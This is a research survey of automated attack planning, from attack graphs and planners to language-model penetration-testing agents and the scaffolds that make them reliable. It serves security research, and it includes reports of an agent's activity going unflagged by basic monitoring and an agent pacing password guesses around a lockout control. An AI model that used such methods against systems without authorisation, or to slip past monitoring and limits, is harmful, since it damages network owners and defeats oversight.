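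An earlier design proposed one edge at a time and asked the administrator to approve or reject its removal. In simulations on three artificial graphs, with ten questions allowed, it closed every path in 96 to 144 of 512 trials, while Ngo's program did so in 459 to 504. The comparison gives Ngo's program an advantage because its simulated administrator must always remove an edge, whereas a real one might decide that the company needs every edge on a path.

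Ngo's second model allows for that outcome. The program prompts the administrator to decide on one edge at a time, and stops when the removed edges form a cut or when the edges that have to stay form a complete path. If they form a complete path, no acceptable set of removals will keep the attacker out. The program also generalises from each answer. If the administrator removes an inactive account's full control over some object, the program treats any edge with the same risks and more as removable too.

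Both models simulated the administrators, even in the test on the real organisation's data. The results show how many questions a program would need to ask if administrators behaved as assumed, but not which permissions real administrators would give up.

### Proving that no route exists

The strongest case for fixed controls is that software can sometimes prove that they leave no path. If the proof's assumptions hold, it applies to every attacker, however capable or fast, and to any number of attempts. Responsive defences cannot offer this guarantee, because people may overlook an alert or react too late.

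The most developed form of such proof is reachability checking, in which software works out from a network's configuration which connections are possible. Testing a connection shows only what happened to one message at one moment. Under the older internet address system, still widely used, a single machine could receive traffic from over four billion addresses on 65,536 ports (numbered channels that keep different programs' traffic apart), which makes about 280 trillion combinations. A reachability checker can cover them all without sending any traffic, because it handles whole ranges of addresses and ports at once.

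Amazon built such a checker, called Tiros, for customers of its cloud service AWS. Backes et al. explain in *Reachability Analysis for AWS-Based Networks* that Tiros translates the behaviour of AWS's networking components into logic and passes the result to existing theorem provers. Bayless, Cook and colleagues (2019) count more than 50 networking concepts in AWS, so the translation has much to cover. A user can then ask, for example, for every open path from the internet to any machine in a private network. According to the *TIROS* entry in ProVerB, a catalogue of verification tools, Tiros can handle hundreds of thousands of machines, routers and firewall rules. One of the programs it uses, Soufflé, works with Datalog, the language in which MulVAL's rules are written.

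AWS customers can run this kind of check themselves with Reachability Analyzer, which uses Tiros's model of the network, as *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths* explains. The user names a source and a destination. According to AWS's *What is Reachability Analyzer?*, the tool lists each hop between them if a connection is possible, and identifies the blocking component if not.

Zelkova, another Amazon tool, checks permissions instead of connections. It translates an access policy into a logical formula and has a solver look for a request that the policy would allow but a stricter reference policy would refuse. Suppose a company's reference policy lets only its backup service read stored backups. If the solver finds a request from someone else that the access policy allows, that request is a concrete example of the mistake. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the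 proof covers every possible request, including those a tester might miss.

Such proofs need an accurate model of the system, and *One Click Formal Methods* (2019) identifies finding one as a key difficulty in proving that large systems are secure. Cloud networks are relatively easy to model because customers define them through settings that software can read, and the provider knows how each component should behave. An office network with equipment from many makers and undocumented exceptions is much harder.

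An attack path can remain even when a proof about connections is correct. In the six-node network, a reachability checker could prove that the firewall blocks W→C and P→C, but both attack paths would remain. Zelkova could check the permissions for each system, but it would not detect the reused administrator password, because the password is not in any policy.

Proving that no intruder can take control of C requires a model that also includes passwords, logins, software flaws and phishing. A logical attack graph can in principle include all of these. If MulVAL cannot derive control of a machine from its facts and rules, this proves that no path to it exists in the model. The Swedish test showed that such a proof is of little use when those facts and rules are incomplete.

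Reachability checkers work with better data, but they have gaps too. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* states that the tool does not consider whether the destination machines are working. This does not harm security, because the only possible error is reporting a path that is temporarily unusable. More seriously, the tool does not support firewall rules based on lists of domain names, or rules written for Suricata, a program that inspects the content of traffic. The proof also assumes that the firewall has no unknown flaw, and it applies only to the configuration the tool read, so a company has to run the check again after every change.

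### A five-step chain in a government research cloud

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, used such models to look for misconfigurations in its own AWS environment. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of its research platform's staging copy, a separate version for trying out changes. The copy held no real data but had the same defences as the live platform, and the findings applied to both. The assumed intruder already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted other researchers' data, higher privileges or credentials.

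AISI compared three ways of using the models:

- a coding agent reviewed the platform's source code
- an autonomous agent attacked the staging copy
- a security researcher directed a model, approved each action and followed up the most promising leads by hand

The code review was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports of serious problems, but many of the problems were less serious than the model had rated them or impossible to exploit. Some reports described deliberate design choices, and others overlooked protections elsewhere in the code. The code review took the most human time of any method because experienced engineers had to sort through these reports.

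The autonomous agent and the researcher working with a model both found a real route. A flaw in how the environment kept users apart allowed an ordinary researcher to reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. Exploiting it took five independent steps in sequence. One model found the whole chain for under £150, and model usage for the entire project cost less than £1,000. The engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought that routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the misconfiguration.

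This is good evidence that a model can cheaply find a path that a competent team has overlooked in its own fixed controls. AISI does not say whether anyone had run a reachability or permission check on the platform, so the result is not evidence against formal proof. Such a check would have excluded the chain only if its model of the platform covered all five steps and someone had thought to ask whether one researcher could reach another's data. Now that the engineers know the route, they can turn that question into a test that software runs after each change, at least for the steps that the software can represent.

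AISI also recorded whether its monitoring detected the agent. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system identified some of it as abnormal, including repeated attempts to assume other credentials and unexpected traffic from the staging environment.

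## Planning an attack without a map, 2005–2022

MulVAL, BloodHound and the edge-blocking programs all start from a description of the network. An intruder who breaks in from outside has no such description and must learn about the network by probing it. From 2005, AI researchers treated this as a problem of deciding which action to take next, given what the intruder has learned so far. Their first programs still needed a complete description of the network, but later ones could plan with parts of it missing.

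### Actions with preconditions and effects

In classical planning, a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The user describes each action by its preconditions and effects, as with the Carnegie Mellon group's model checker. In the six-node network, the step from the database D to the backup server B is one use of this action:

| Part of the action | Moving from X to Y with a shared service account |
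|---|---|
| Preconditions | The intruder controls X; X can connect to Y; the service account on X has administrator rights on Y |
| Effect | The intruder controls Y |
| Cost | 10 minutes |

The planner checks all 30 ordered pairs of nodes and finds that the preconditions can hold for X = D and Y = B. A MulVAL rule has a similar form, but a planner's action can also make facts false, so the planner does not have to assume monotonicity. The planner also stops once it finds one plan, without computing everything else the intruder could reach.

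In *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning*, Boddy, Gohde and colleagues (2005) used a planner to find ways a dishonest employee could read a secret document. Their model had four computers, a firewall and 56 kinds of action. It also covered rooms, door keys and which colleagues would follow whose instructions. Whenever the planner found an attack, the researchers changed a line or two of the model to block it and ran the planner again.

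In the first plan, the employee captured the administrator's password as it crossed the network unencrypted. The researchers then closed the firewall to the administration service, and in the next plan the employee went into a colleague's office and read the document over his shoulder. After they took away access to the office, the employee broke into the colleague's computer instead. The planner found seven attacks before it ran out of routes, then two more when the researchers made the administrator an accomplice.

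The plans had between 18 and 44 steps, and the planner found each in under five seconds. An attacker whose route was blocked could therefore quickly plan another, as long as one remained. A defender can find the routes just as quickly and close them in advance. However, the experts who reviewed the model thought a realistic one would have to be about ten times as large.

Core Security applied planning on a larger scale, with a planner for Core Impact, its software for penetration tests. Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte built the planner and described it in *Attack Planning in the Real World* (2013), first presented in 2010. Core Impact contained about 700 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, and almost 300 of them worked over a network. Software translated each of these into one action per operating system the exploit could attack, which gave about 1,800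 actions.

The system planned an attack on a simulated network of 480 machines in 25 seconds. In another test, the intruder had to pass through up to twenty machines in turn, which took a plan of more than sixty steps. Planning time rose slowly as the number of machines in the chain grew, and memory use did not rise. Core Impact could then carry out the plan, which exposes false paths, and the researchers did this on a set of test networks.

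The planner needed a list of machines, operating systems and open ports, so Core Impact first scanned the whole network. The 25 seconds did not include this scan. Such scans take time, generate a lot of traffic and still leave some details uncertain.

### When a scan is worth its cost

A person breaking into a network would scan a machine only when the answer might change what to do next. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013), in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, reproduced this behaviour in work first published in 2012. They used a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a model for choosing actions when the true situation is hidden. It has five parts:

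- **States** are the situations that might be true, such as which programs a machine runs and whether the intruder controls it.
- **Actions** are scans, exploits and giving up.
- **Observations** are what the intruder sees after an action, such as an open port or a failed exploit.
- **Beliefs** give each state a probability, which changes with every observation.
- **Rewards** are the value of captured machines minus the cost of actions in time and risk of detection.

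The solution to a POMDP is a policy, which gives the best action for each belief. *Automated planning for remote penetration testing* (2009) had already used POMDP techniques to plan tests without prior knowledge of the target.

Whether an intruder should scan the web server W in the six-node network before trying an exploit depends on *p*, the chance that W is unpatched. Suppose that capturing W earns 100 points, trying the exploit subtracts 10, and scanning subtracts 2. Suppose also that the exploit always works if W is unpatched, and that a scan shows for certain whether it is. An immediate attempt then earns 100*p* − 10 points on average. Scanning first earns 90*p* − 2, because the intruder tries the exploit only when it will work.

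| Chance that W is unpatched | Attempt at once | Scan first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 79 |

At a probability of 0.9, the scan is a waste because the intruder would almost certainly go ahead with the exploit anyway. At 0.05, an intruder who could not scan should leave W alone, but being able to scan makes W worth checking. A scan that took as much effort as the exploit would never be worthwhile here, but it could be if the result also helped the intruder decide on several other exploits.

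An intruder can also learn from failed exploits. In an example from Sarraute and colleagues, a machine may run two programs with known flaws, and a memory protection, if switched on, defeats the exploits for both. A successful exploit adds 100 to the score, and every action subtracts 10. Thirty days after the last test, the chance that the protection is on is over 70%. After a scan finds the first program, the exploit for the second has about a 20% chance of working, so its expected score is 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10. If the first exploit is tried and fails, the protection is probably on. The second exploit's chance of working then drops to about 5% and its expected score to −5, so the policy is to give up on that machine. In a model that treated the two exploits as independent, the chance would remain at 20%.

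This one machine has 20 possible states. The number multiplies with each further machine, so ten such machines would have trillions of joint states. Sarraute and colleagues therefore split the problem into four levels:

1. They divide the network wherever every route to some part leads through a single subnetwork, and plan the attack on each part separately.
2. Within a part, they compare the possible routes one by one.
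3. For each subnetwork on a route, they choose which machine to attack first through the firewall. From there the intruder can reach the others without crossing it.
4. They solve a POMDP for each single machine, and reuse the answer whenever the same case comes up again.

The method works backwards and adds the value of whatever lies behind a machine to the machine's own value. In the six-node network, B would be worth attacking mainly because it leads to the domain controller C.

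With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, the calculation took less than 37 seconds. On networks of up to six machines, the researchers could also solve a single POMDP for the whole network. Compared with that solution, splitting the problem lost about 2% of the attack's value on average and 14% at worst. The average loss grew with the number of machines, reaching 4.4% at six, so the loss at 100 machines can't be determined from these results.

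The intruder in this model still knows the layout of the network and the firewall rules, and is uncertain only about the software on each machine. This assumption suits a company that tests itself regularly, but an outsider would know less. The researchers had also not yet compared their method with Core Security's practice of scanning everything before planning, so they had not shown that selective scanning was more efficient overall.

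### From "Dijkstra" to "Turing Test++"

Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, arranged the existing models by how they handle what the attacker does not know:

| What the attacker knows at the start | Model | The flaw in W |
|---|---|---|
| The full configuration | Classical planning | W is unpatched, so the exploit works |
| How often each action succeeds | Markov decision process | The exploit works half the time |
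| How likely each configuration is | POMDP | W is either patched or not, and each action may give evidence about which |

Hoffmann also ordered the models by how much the attacker's actions interact. In the simplest case, the attacker knows everything and each action only extends control from one machine to the next. Planning a route to one target is then a shortest-path problem, which Dijkstra's algorithm solves. Hoffmann pointed out that Core Security's model fit this case, despite its 1,800 actions. The company used a general planner because it was available off the shelf and easy to extend.

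The other extreme is a program that behaves like a human hacker. It would have to guess passwords from common knowledge and deceive staff in conversation. Passing for a person in conversation, the classical Turing test, would be only part of its task.

Models in the middle row need much less data than a POMDP. *An Algorithm to Find Optimal Attack Paths in Nondeterministic Scenarios* (Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes, 2013) had already explored models of this general kind. But a plain Markov decision process treats repeated attempts at an exploit as independent. If each attempt has a 0.3 chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed 97% of the time. On a real machine without the flaw, all ten would fail. Hoffmann therefore allowed each exploit only once per machine, which makes sense as long as the machine's configuration does not change.

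POMDPs avoid this mistake but require initial probabilities, and Hoffmann called the question of how to obtain them "still wide open". Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues (2017), in *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing*, proposed another compromise, contingent planning, in which a plan branches on what the attacker observes.

None of these models includes a defender who responds to the attack. Hoffmann left defenders out partly for simplicity and partly because he thought an intrusion was basically over once they noticed it. The models therefore treat detection only as a penalty or a limit on risk, so the planner can choose a route that is less likely to be detected but cannot prepare for a defender changing a password or disconnecting a machine.

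### Learning by trial and error

Planners need a description of what each action does. A reinforcement learning agent instead tries actions and learns from the rewards which ones work. It needs many attempts, so researchers train it in a simulator.

Schwartz (2019), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, built one called the Network Attack Simulator at the University of Queensland, under Hanna Kurniawati's supervision. Two of the three learning methods in the study keep a table with a value *Q* for every action *a* in every state *s*. After each action they update the table:

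*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + 0.1 × [*r* + 0.99 × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the new state, and the maximum covers every action *a*′ available there. Suppose capturing C in the six-node network adds 10 to the reward and each action subtracts 1. The first time the agent goes from B to C, the reward is 9 and the value of that step rises from 0 to 0.9. Over many attempts, this value spreads back to the steps that lead to B. The third method replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the values.

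Schwartz tested all three on simulated networks of 16 machines, two of which held valuable data. An attack had to capture at least three machines, and the simulator stopped it after 500 actions. The agents knew the layout but not which exploits would work. Their performance levelled off after roughly 100 to somewhat over 1,000 practice attacks, depending on the network and the method. The table compares them with an agent that acted at random; the numbers of actions are calculated from the rewards.

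| Network | Random agent: attacks completed | Random agent: best run | Trained agents: attacks completed | Trained agents: best runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single site | 97% | 69 actions | 90–100% | 3–4 actions |
| Standard | 40% | 118 actions | 97–100% | 4 actions |
| Several sites | 53% | 197 actions | 97–100% | 4–5 actions |

These networks were easy to break into, since even random actions often worked within the limit. The agents learned to do it quickly. A run that captures three machines in three actions contains no scans, because the agent already knew which exploit worked on which machine from attacking the same network many times. During training, it had in effect learned the rest of the map, but this took many failed attempts that a real defender might have noticed.

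These methods did worse on larger networks. Schwartz trained new agents for two minutes each on networks of up to 43 machines. The performance of the neural network and one of the table methods fell quickly above 18 machines. The other table method performed well until 33 or 38 machines (the thesis gives both figures), but at 43 it did worse than random. Longer training might have helped, up to a point.

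Such an agent is also of little use on an unfamiliar network. Its neural network has fixed inputs for each machine and a fixed output for each action on each machine, so an agent trained on 16 machines cannot handle a seventeenth. It could run on a different network of 16 machines, but it would apply what it had learned about the old machines to the new ones.

Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) announced a similar simulator, CyberBattleSim, for studying how agents move through a company network. Its machines are abstractions that run no real software. Windows Central's *Microsoft took a lesson from video games to secure PCs with AI* quotes the company as saying that this "prohibits direct application to real-world systems" and so guards against misuse.

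CybORG, another simulator, can also run its exercises on virtual machines. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes its standard network, which represents a manufacturing plant with five staff computers, four servers and three machines for operations. Early attack agents learned only simplified exercises on a single subnetwork with a few machines, according to *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness* (2026). CybORG is mainly meant for training defenders, according to *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), but *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) points out that these defenders have fewer actions available than real security staff. An attacker trained against them would therefore be unprepared for some real responses.

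### Attempts to close the gap

The reality gap is the performance an agent loses when it moves from a simulator to real systems. One way to narrow it is to train on an emulated network of virtual machines running real software. *CyGIL* (2021) trained its agents this way and gave them existing attack tools. But training on an emulated network is slow. If each action took one second, 1,000 practice attacks of 100 actions each would take about 28 hours, whereas Schwartz's table methods completed more than 170,000 attacks in two minutes. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) therefore paired CyGIL's emulated network with a simulator that mirrors it. NASimEmu also combines the two, but *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025) warns that its emulated networks take a lot of effort to set up and maintain.

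An agent can still memorise a single network in a more realistic simulator. *NASimJax* (2026) therefore draws a new network for each practice attack and rewards the agent for its average result across all of them. The agent benefits from scanning because an exploit that worked on the last network may fail on the next. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) drops another of Schwartz's assumptions by having agents discover the network's layout as they go.

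These changes make the training problem more like the one an outside intruder faces, but also harder. The 2025 survey still listed a reality gap and trouble with large networks among the weaknesses of CybORG++, a successor to CybORG.

### Actions that nobody has written down

By 2022, researchers had shown that software could plan an attack with incomplete knowledge of a network. It could determine when a scan was worth running, revise the plan after a failed exploit, and drop a poor target. Planning took less than a minute for networks of about 100 machines with a known layout.

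The remaining obstacle was the list of actions. A planner can combine actions in ways its designers did not foresee, but it can only use actions that someone has described. Reinforcement learning has the same limit, because the simulator's programmers decide which actions exist and what they do. In the six-node network, Core Security's exploits might include one for the web server's flaw. To continue to the database, a planner would also need an action for finding a password in a settings file.

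Adding an action can mean changing many others. Boddy and colleagues give the example of an intruder who recovers secrets from the part of a disk that a computer uses as overflow memory. They could describe the theft with one new action, but they would also have to revise every existing action that might leave a secret there, such as an email program storing a password.

The lists of actions remained short or specialised for years. *From Sands to Mansions* (2024) found that ChainReactor, which it considered the leading attack planner, used only about 30 actions, all for gaining higher privileges. The actions in *Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration* (2026) still came from its authors' analysis of how intruders behave. *CVE2AP* (2026) uses language models to write attack steps in a form that a planner can read. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues,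 2026) lists several systems that combine a planner with a language model.

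## Language-model agents that carry out attacks, from 2023

Unlike a planner, a language model can propose steps that nobody has listed for it, because its training text includes a great deal about computers and how people break into them. To turn a model into an agent, developers put it in a loop:

1. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, gives the model a goal and some facts about the target.
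2. The model writes a command.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the context, the text that the model reads before each new step.
4. The model reads the output and writes the next command. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal, gives up or runs out of time.

In the six-node network, an agent that controlled the web server W could open the website's settings file, recognise the password in it and try it on the database D, even if nobody had defined that action. But a language model can also write a faulty command, misread the output or lose track of a password it found an hour earlier, whereas a planner keeps exact records. Most designs since 2023 are meant to keep the model's flexibility while compensating for these weaknesses.

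### PentestGPT and single machines

In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard on 13 practice machines, each built with a known way in. They divided the work into 182 sub-tasks. The models suggested each step, and the researchers carried it out and reported the result.

The models were good at single sub-tasks, such as using a tool or interpreting its output, but they lost track of the test as a whole. They concentrated on whatever had come up most recently and neglected openings they had found earlier.

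Deng and colleagues then built PentestGPT, which has three modules. One keeps a task tree, a written outline of what the test has covered and what remains. Another turns the chosen task into detailed instructions, and the third condenses long outputs. PentestGPT completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 used directly. It also solved four of ten current challenges on the practice site Hack The Box, for $131.50 in model fees.

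With one undefended machine per target, there was hardly any layout to learn. PentestGPT also depended on a person to run its commands.

### Incalmo and networks of 22 to 50 machines

An intruder in a company network has to use one machine to reach the next. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 machines to see whether agents could do this. Nobody defended the networks, and known software flaws and misconfigurations led to valuable data or key machines. The agent received its goal and the range of addresses visible from outside, and had to discover the rest.

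Existing agents failed almost completely. In a first trial on ten of the networks, PentestGPT stopped after at most six commands. The best agent was a simple loop with a prompt that the researchers wrote with an expert from a model company. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of its tasks did not contribute to a working attack, and many of the useful ones failed because the commands were wrong. Long outputs also filled the context window; one command returned over 30,000 characters of file paths.

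Incalmo puts a layer of software between the model and the network. The model chooses among five tasks instead of writing commands. It can scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine for information, or copy data out. Conventional programs then carry out the task, using a library of known exploits when needed. Incalmo also stores the agent's findings in a database and uses them to compute an attack graph of possible paths. Unlike MulVAL's graph, this one grows as the agent learns more.

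The table compares Incalmo with the plain loop on all 40 networks. Both used Claude Sonnet 4 and had five attempts per network, each lasting up to 75 minutes.

| Result | With the layer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Captured at least one target in at least one attempt | 37 networks | 3 networks |
| Captured at least one target in every attempt | 28 | 0 |
| Captured at least half the targets, all attempts combined | 21 | 0 |
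| Captured every target, all attempts combined | 9 | 0 |

The figure of 37 out of 40 is therefore the most generous count. The difference is still very large, and successful attacks took only 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

To find out which part of the layer mattered most, Singer and colleagues removed the five tasks and let ten models choose among 19 smaller steps. None succeeded on any of ten networks. When the models kept the five tasks but could not consult the database and the attack graph, they succeeded on one to five fewer networks than with the full layer. Reliable execution therefore mattered more than the attack graph. It also mattered more than model size, since small models with the layer beat large ones without it.

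Incalmo gained this reliability partly by bringing back the planner's fixed list of actions, so it can exploit a flaw only if its library contains an exploit for it. The three networks where it failed required one scan from outside and another from inside, and the model did not account for the same scan giving different results from different places. In the six-node network, such an agent might scan from the outside world, miss the database, and not scan again after taking the web server.

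### First tests on the Game of Active Directory

The Game of Active Directory is a public practice lab with five Windows servers in three domains. Its builders filled it with misconfigurations and simulated users who log in and open files. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, gave an agent a machine inside this network. The network had no defenders, and the agent had no account on it. The agent had the servers' addresses and a list of likely user names, but no information about which permissions or passwords connected them.

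The agent used two OpenAI models. The stronger one, o1, kept a task tree and chose the next task, while GPT-4o wrote and ran the commands. The agent took over at least one account in each of six two-hour runs, and five different accounts in all. It averaged 1.8 accounts per run, at about $17 per account. It succeeded even though 35.9% of its commands were invalid, because it could often read the error message and correct the mistake.

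The agent took some steps that conventional scanners do not. It read files in shared folders, recognised a user's password in a script and planned further attacks with it. It also noticed that the user names came from *Game of Thrones* and suggested passwords to match. It was less good at following hints. When a message between two users contained a likely password, the agent neither matched the names to accounts nor tried the password.

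The lab had a fixed control that locked accounts after too many wrong passwords, and Happe and Cito had told the agent not to trigger it. In one run the agent split its guesses into batches and did other work in between, which shows it could plan around a simple limit that it knew about.

The agent made poor use of BloodHound, which could have searched the directory for complete paths. It collected the data but could not open BloodHound's graphical interface, so it installed a text tool and used it to read the raw data.

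Happe and Cito (2026) later published a replication report under the same title. It lists five combinations of models that they eventually tested, and advises rebuilding the lab after each run because the agent's attacks can damage it. On a real network, such damage could alert the owner.

### ARTEMIS on a live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares ten professionals, six existing agents and a new agent called ARTEMIS. The tests took place on the computer science network of a large university, with about 8,000 machines, rather than in a practice lab, where attack paths are put in deliberately. Lin and colleagues asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours, and counted ARTEMIS's findings from its first ten hours.

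In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among other agents, up to eight at once in this test. ARTEMIS saves summaries of its progress so that it can clear the context and continue, and a separate module checks each finding before submission.

The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid, while the winner submitted 13 valid ones. The scaffold made a large difference. With the same model, GPT-5, the other version of ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points, OpenAI's coding agent Codex 38.6 and a simpler agent called CyAgent 19.4. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes. Claude Code and another agent refused the task, and Incalmo found nothing because it got stuck in early scanning.

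Incalmo's failure suggests that its 37 successes depended partly on networks that suited its five tasks. ARTEMIS had more freedom, but it submitted more false findings than the professionals and had trouble with graphical programs.

Participants knew which parts of the network they could test and had an ordinary student's account, but had to discover the network's layout. The university's usual firewalls and patching rules applied, and its more sensitive systems had intrusion detection. But the IT department knew about the test and watched for damage, so the result shows little about whether defenders would have stopped an intruder. Participants earned points for separate vulnerabilities, according to how serious and technically difficult they were, so the scores do not measure whether a participant could follow an attack path to a chosen target.

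### Joining explicit search to a model

A conventional program can also compensate for a model's poor record-keeping by doing the planning. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) presents CheckMate, which reverses Incalmo's division of labour. A classical planner chooses the next action, a language-model agent carries it out, and a model interprets the result and updates the planner's record.

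In the six-node network, CheckMate's planner might choose to search W for stored passwords. The agent would decide which files to open, and the planner would record any password the agent found and consider an attack on D. The planner does not need a complete description of the network in advance, because it adds each result to its record. It chooses from predefined actions, but an action can be as broad as "search this machine", so the agent can decide how to carry it out.

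AEGIS starts with far more knowledge. *AEGIS* (2026) describes it as a way to generate attack paths for large cyber defence exercises. It receives a list of the machines and credentials that give it direct access to all of them, and works in three stages:

1. **Scanning.** AEGIS lists the software on every machine and tests connections from each machine to every other. The result is a directed graph that reflects the firewall rules.
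2. **Testing exploits.** It tries each exploit individually and builds an attack graph from those that work.
3. **Searching for a path.** It looks for a route to a goal that the operator has set, and carries out the steps as it searches. Along the way it adds steps that become possible only after a machine falls, such as using what is stored there.

The search uses Monte Carlo tree search, which returns more often to branches that have given good results but still occasionally tries others. Language models help at each stage. In the network scan, for example, the model only selects which scans to run, and scripts carry them out.

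AEGIS is the closest of these systems to an attacker planning against a known layout. It keeps an exploit only after it has worked, which removes one source of false paths. It can also scan from all machines at once, while an intruder has to take control of a machine before scanning from it. AEGIS can still miss a path if its collection lacks the exploit or it does not find the necessary password.

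An intruder would not normally start with such access, and one who controlled every machine would not need a path. The design is more realistic for an owner who wants to find routes before an intruder does, or for an intruder who has stolen the owner's map. It also doesn't show how defenders would affect an attack, because finding a path for an exercise is a separate task from completing it while people respond.

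### Lost credentials, dead ends and misjudged difficulty

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 failed runs from five systems, including PentestGPT and Cochise, the agent that Happe and Cito built.

| What went wrong | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or faulty command | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
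| Credentials or other findings forgotten | 18% |
| Early commitment to one path | 16% |
| Endless scouting that never led to an attack | 12% |
| Separate stages completed but not joined together | 12% |

Better tools and documentation can fix the problems in the top two rows. They resolved 68% of failures on web challenges that took one to three steps, but 79% of failures remained on the Game of Active Directory, where an attack takes five to ten steps.

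An agent can lose track of credentials even when it writes everything down. In Happe and Cito's first tests, one model would extract an encrypted password and report it, and the other would then order an attempt to crack the password without including it in the order. The agent then had to search its files for the password or capture it again.

The same tests show how agents pursue dead ends. At least once in every run, the planning model issued the same task more than five times in a row, although an average of 6.5 other leads were still open at the end. In another case, the original PentestGPT tried 47 times to crack a password and never considered a flaw that made cracking unnecessary.

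Deng and colleagues trace these failures to one cause: agents cannot tell whether a path needs three more steps or 30. Their new system, PentestGPT v2, therefore gives each path a difficulty score:

difficulty = 0.3 × *H* + 0.3 × (1 − *E*) + 0.2 × *C* + 0.2 × (1 − *S*)

All four quantities run from 0 to 1. *H* is the estimated number of remaining steps compared with the other paths, *E* is the strength of the evidence that the path works, *C* is the share of the context already used, and *S* is the success rate on this path so far. *H* uses only the comparison between paths because the model ranked them fairly well, although its estimates of remaining steps were off by about four on average.

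Suppose an agent in the six-node network controls W and has confirmed that the stored password works on D. This path is the shorter of its two, so *H* = 0, and the password is confirmed, so *E* = 1. If the context is 20% full and *S* starts at 0.5, the path's difficulty is 0.14. The firewall blocks the other path, a direct attack on the domain controller C. With *H* = 1, weak evidence (*E* = 0.3) and three failed attempts (*S* = 0.2), that path's difficulty is 0.71.

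The agent attacks when a path's score is below 0.3 and gathers more information first when the score is above 0.6. Between those values, the model chooses which to do. The agent drops a path whose score stays above 0.8 after three attempts, but can return to it if it finds a credential that fits. Credentials are kept in a separate database so that they are not lost when the context fills up.

On the Game of Active Directory, PentestGPT v2 took over four of the five machines, while none of four older systems using the same models took over more than two. Adding better tools to a basic agent made no difference on this network. The difficulty score and the search built on it added one machine, and the database added another.

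The score does not show whether a path leads nowhere or requires something new. After three failures, PentestGPT v2 gave up on a practice machine that used an undocumented communication protocol, although there was a way in.

A wider review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026, by researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, found similar problems (Markovic, *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, December 2, 2026). Agents could handle separate stages of an attack but often lost track of credentials, logins and routes between stages. In one benchmark, only 31% of complete attacks succeeded.

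The researchers attribute most failures in lateral movement to the agent's outdated picture of the network. The picture can become outdated even when nobody is defending the network and the firewall rules stay the same, because logins expire and the agent's own actions can lock an account or crash a server. Agents also accepted plausible output as proof that a step had worked. The review therefore recommends that something other than the model that took an action should check whether it succeeded.

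### What newer agents have overcome

Models have become much better at writing commands and using tools. Deng and colleagues tested the same five systems on web challenges with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. Success rates rose from 27–39% with GPT-4o to 40–49% with GPT-5, and the gap between the systems narrowed. Features that compensated for a model's short context or poor knowledge of tools mattered less with the newer model.

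The clearest progress on a multi-machine network comes from a new version of Cochise. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) reduced the agent to 630 lines of code and ran it five times with each of two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Every run took over at least one of the lab's three domains. With each model, three of the five runs took over all three, including the top domain controller, the one machine that PentestGPT v2 had failed to capture.

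The average cost per account fell from about $17 in 2025 to $0.74 with Opus and $0.11 with Gemini. The drop exaggerates the improvement in skill, because an agent that controls a domain controller can obtain all of that domain's accounts at once.

Singer and colleagues found that models needed a separate layer to turn their plans into commands on networks of many machines. In the new Cochise, the models write their own commands, so they no longer need that layer on this lab. But the lab is smaller than Singer and colleagues' networks and has no barriers between its machines.

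Better models do not explain the whole gain. Deng and colleagues had also tested the earlier Cochise with Gemini 3 Flash, and it captured only two of the five machines. The new version adds a separate store for the accounts and facts it finds. In pilot runs, a simpler agent without long-term records gained initial access but did not complete an attack across several machines. Agents have therefore overcome the problem of losing credentials at least partly by keeping better records outside the model.

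The evidence on dead ends is less direct. Cochise has no difficulty score, yet it often finished, so misjudging difficulty no longer prevents success in this lab. Two of five runs with each model still compromised fewer than three domains, and Happe and Cito do not report how much time the agents spent on dead ends.

Published solutions may also have helped, since the Game of Active Directory has been public for years. Happe and Cito looked for signs of memorised answers in their 2025 runs and found none, but newer models have had more chance to see published solutions. A benchmark study cited by He and colleagues detected 71 cases of memorisation in other hacking challenges, and removing these lowered success by 29%.

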